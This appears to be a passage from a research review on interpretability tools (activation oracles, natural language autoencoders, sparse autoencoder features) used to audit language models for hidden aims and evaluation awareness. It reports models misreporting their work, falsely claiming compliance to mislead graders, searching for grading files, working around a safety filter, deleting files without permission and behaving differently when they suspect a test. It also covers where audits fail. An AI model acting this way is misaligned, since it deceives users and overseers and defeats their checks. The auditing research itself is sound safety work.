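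Other tools try to say what an activation represents without splitting it into parts. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples. They give the oracle a question with a placeholder token, then add the activation they want to examine, v, to the oracle's own activation h at that token:

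h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The fraction rescales v to length 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as h. The oracle then answers in ordinary language.

One test used models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous method that used activations. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best previous activation-based method. It also beat the best such method, which used SAEs, on models that had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. Methods that only prompted the model did better than the oracle on one of the three tasks.

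An oracle can answer correctly without detecting a hidden thought. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that it might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people, then took activations from prompts containing only a name. Oracles for openly available models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. One for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The oracles were therefore using information that wasn't in the text, but they were usually wrong. They also tend to answer even when their accuracy is little better than chance, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty.

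#### Natural language autoencoders

If researchers ask an oracle whether a model is hiding something, it may invent a plausible secret because the question suggests one. Natural language autoencoders don't use a question. A language model called the verbaliser turns an activation into a few short passages of text, and a second model, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. As with an SAE, training rewards a small reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance, so these too leave a large share unexplained.

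In the audit of the model with the secret aim, agents with this tool found the cause of its behaviour without access to training data, whereas SAEs didn't help them find it. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the verbaliser then described this as an instance of known reward-model biases. The tool mainly helped agents see what the biases had in common, and didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

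The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under audit, so it already had some knowledge of the fictional study, and a statement about reward-model bias could have come partly from that knowledge. The method remains usable because an auditor could make such a copy in practice. The results also depended on the layer, as the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

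Verbalisers also produce made-up claims. Given a text about Korean history, one described it as referring to a particular historical record that it didn't mention. People can't check claims about a model's thoughts against the text, as they can with this one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often correct than details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at several tokens. They use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

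In one investigation, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception at the misreported answer but not before it. A circuit graph built from SAE features then showed that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and that this earlier answer had more influence than the calculator's result. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but probably hadn't planned to deceive the user. Decomposition helped here because it showed how one step led to another, which the descriptions didn't.

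### What researchers found in commercial models

Nobody planted a secret in the commercial versions of Claude, so findings from these models are closer to what safety researchers want to detect. One concern is that models may behave better when they recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They used a verbaliser to describe the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and checked whether any description mentioned an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, at least one description did so in more than 5% of transcripts. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

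Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure responded as it should. The measure fell or stayed level when they made the prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test. Among 50 transcripts from internal programming sessions, it flagged only two, both about designing evaluations. But it missed some known cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it showed suspicion less often than the model's own writing did, probably because it sampled only 50 tokens of a long answer.

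They also describe a case that looks more like hidden deception. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts in a program. It used one anyway and added a line declaring that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations suggested that the model was thinking about whoever would grade the work and meant the line to mislead them. None of this appeared in what it wrote. Someone reading the program could have seen that the line was false, but the activations provided evidence about why the model added it.

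Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes applying SAEs to training transcripts on a large scale. The researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. They flagged transcripts where a feature was unusually active, then removed those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. In one of the remaining transcripts, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for files about how graders would score its work.

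The model's search commands were visible in the transcript, so a reader could have seen them without the feature. The feature helped by picking out that transcript from a large number of others. The account includes examples of what the system found but no estimate of how much it missed.

Features and verbal descriptions can complement each other. In one case, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from adding a setting that would have bypassed permission checks. The model wrote that the filter was right, then gave the user instructions for adding the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and breaking policy were active, although the model's text mentioned none of these. The verbal descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features showed that the model was getting around a check, but did not show that it thought this was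 wrong.

### One feature with opposite effects

Mythos Preview sometimes deleted files or took other destructive actions without permission, and features for such transgressions were often active when it did. Anthropic found that these features made the action more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, where they drew the model's attention to the risk and led to caution or refusal. Suppressing the features to prevent destructive actions could therefore make the model behave more aggressively in the second kind of context.

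An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model deletes a file when the following score is above zero:

score = b + e·s

Here, s is the strength of a "breaking a rule" feature, e is the feature's effect in the current context, and b is the effect of everything else.

| Context | b | e | Score when s = 1 | Score when s = 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Old project folder | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5, deletes | −1, doesn't delete |
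| Shared database | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5, doesn't delete | 1, deletes |

The feature has the same label and strength in both contexts, but suppressing it prevents a deletion in the project folder and causes one in the shared database. Its average effect is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average might conclude that the feature had no influence.

A feature's label can also mislead reviewers about its effect. In experiments on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, when the model was steered towards peaceful or relaxed emotions, it paused to think less often and took destructive actions more often. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. A reviewer who approved features one at a time would probably consider calm safer than paranoia. Reviewers therefore have to check a feature's effects in each context as well as its label.

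### How far planted secrets resemble real ones

Planted secrets are probably unusually easy to find, because researchers usually add them through a short period of training on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. An aim that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out across those representations. Some researchers try to reduce this problem by mixing in unrelated training data. Two of the three groups of secret-keeping models that Karvonen and colleagues tested were trained on data that was 90% ordinary chat.

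Planted secrets can also be harder to find in one respect, because researchers often train models to resist questioning. A model that learned bad behaviour by accident may not have had this training. But a model capable of deliberate deception might become good at avoiding detection without it.

The agents' success on the 56 models varied widely with how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which group, if either, a naturally deceptive model would resemble.

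An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret. If 10% of models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit catches 22% of them and never flags a model without one, a model that passes still has an 8.0% chance of having a hidden behaviour. On the easiest group, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs, and at that rate the chance would fall to about 1.5%.

Even these figures are optimistic, because real audits will sometimes report hidden behaviour in models that have none. The test can't measure how often, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent always has to make ten guesses, which would all be wrong for a model without one.

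Repeating a failed audit may not help much, because the same tool often fails repeatedly on the same hidden behaviour. If each run independently had a 22% chance of success, the chance of 16 failures in a row would be less than 2%. One model was trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to treat everyone else normally. Agents rarely found this behaviour through chat, and none of the tools that used activations helped. Another tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, and in many of them the user claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, agents found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.
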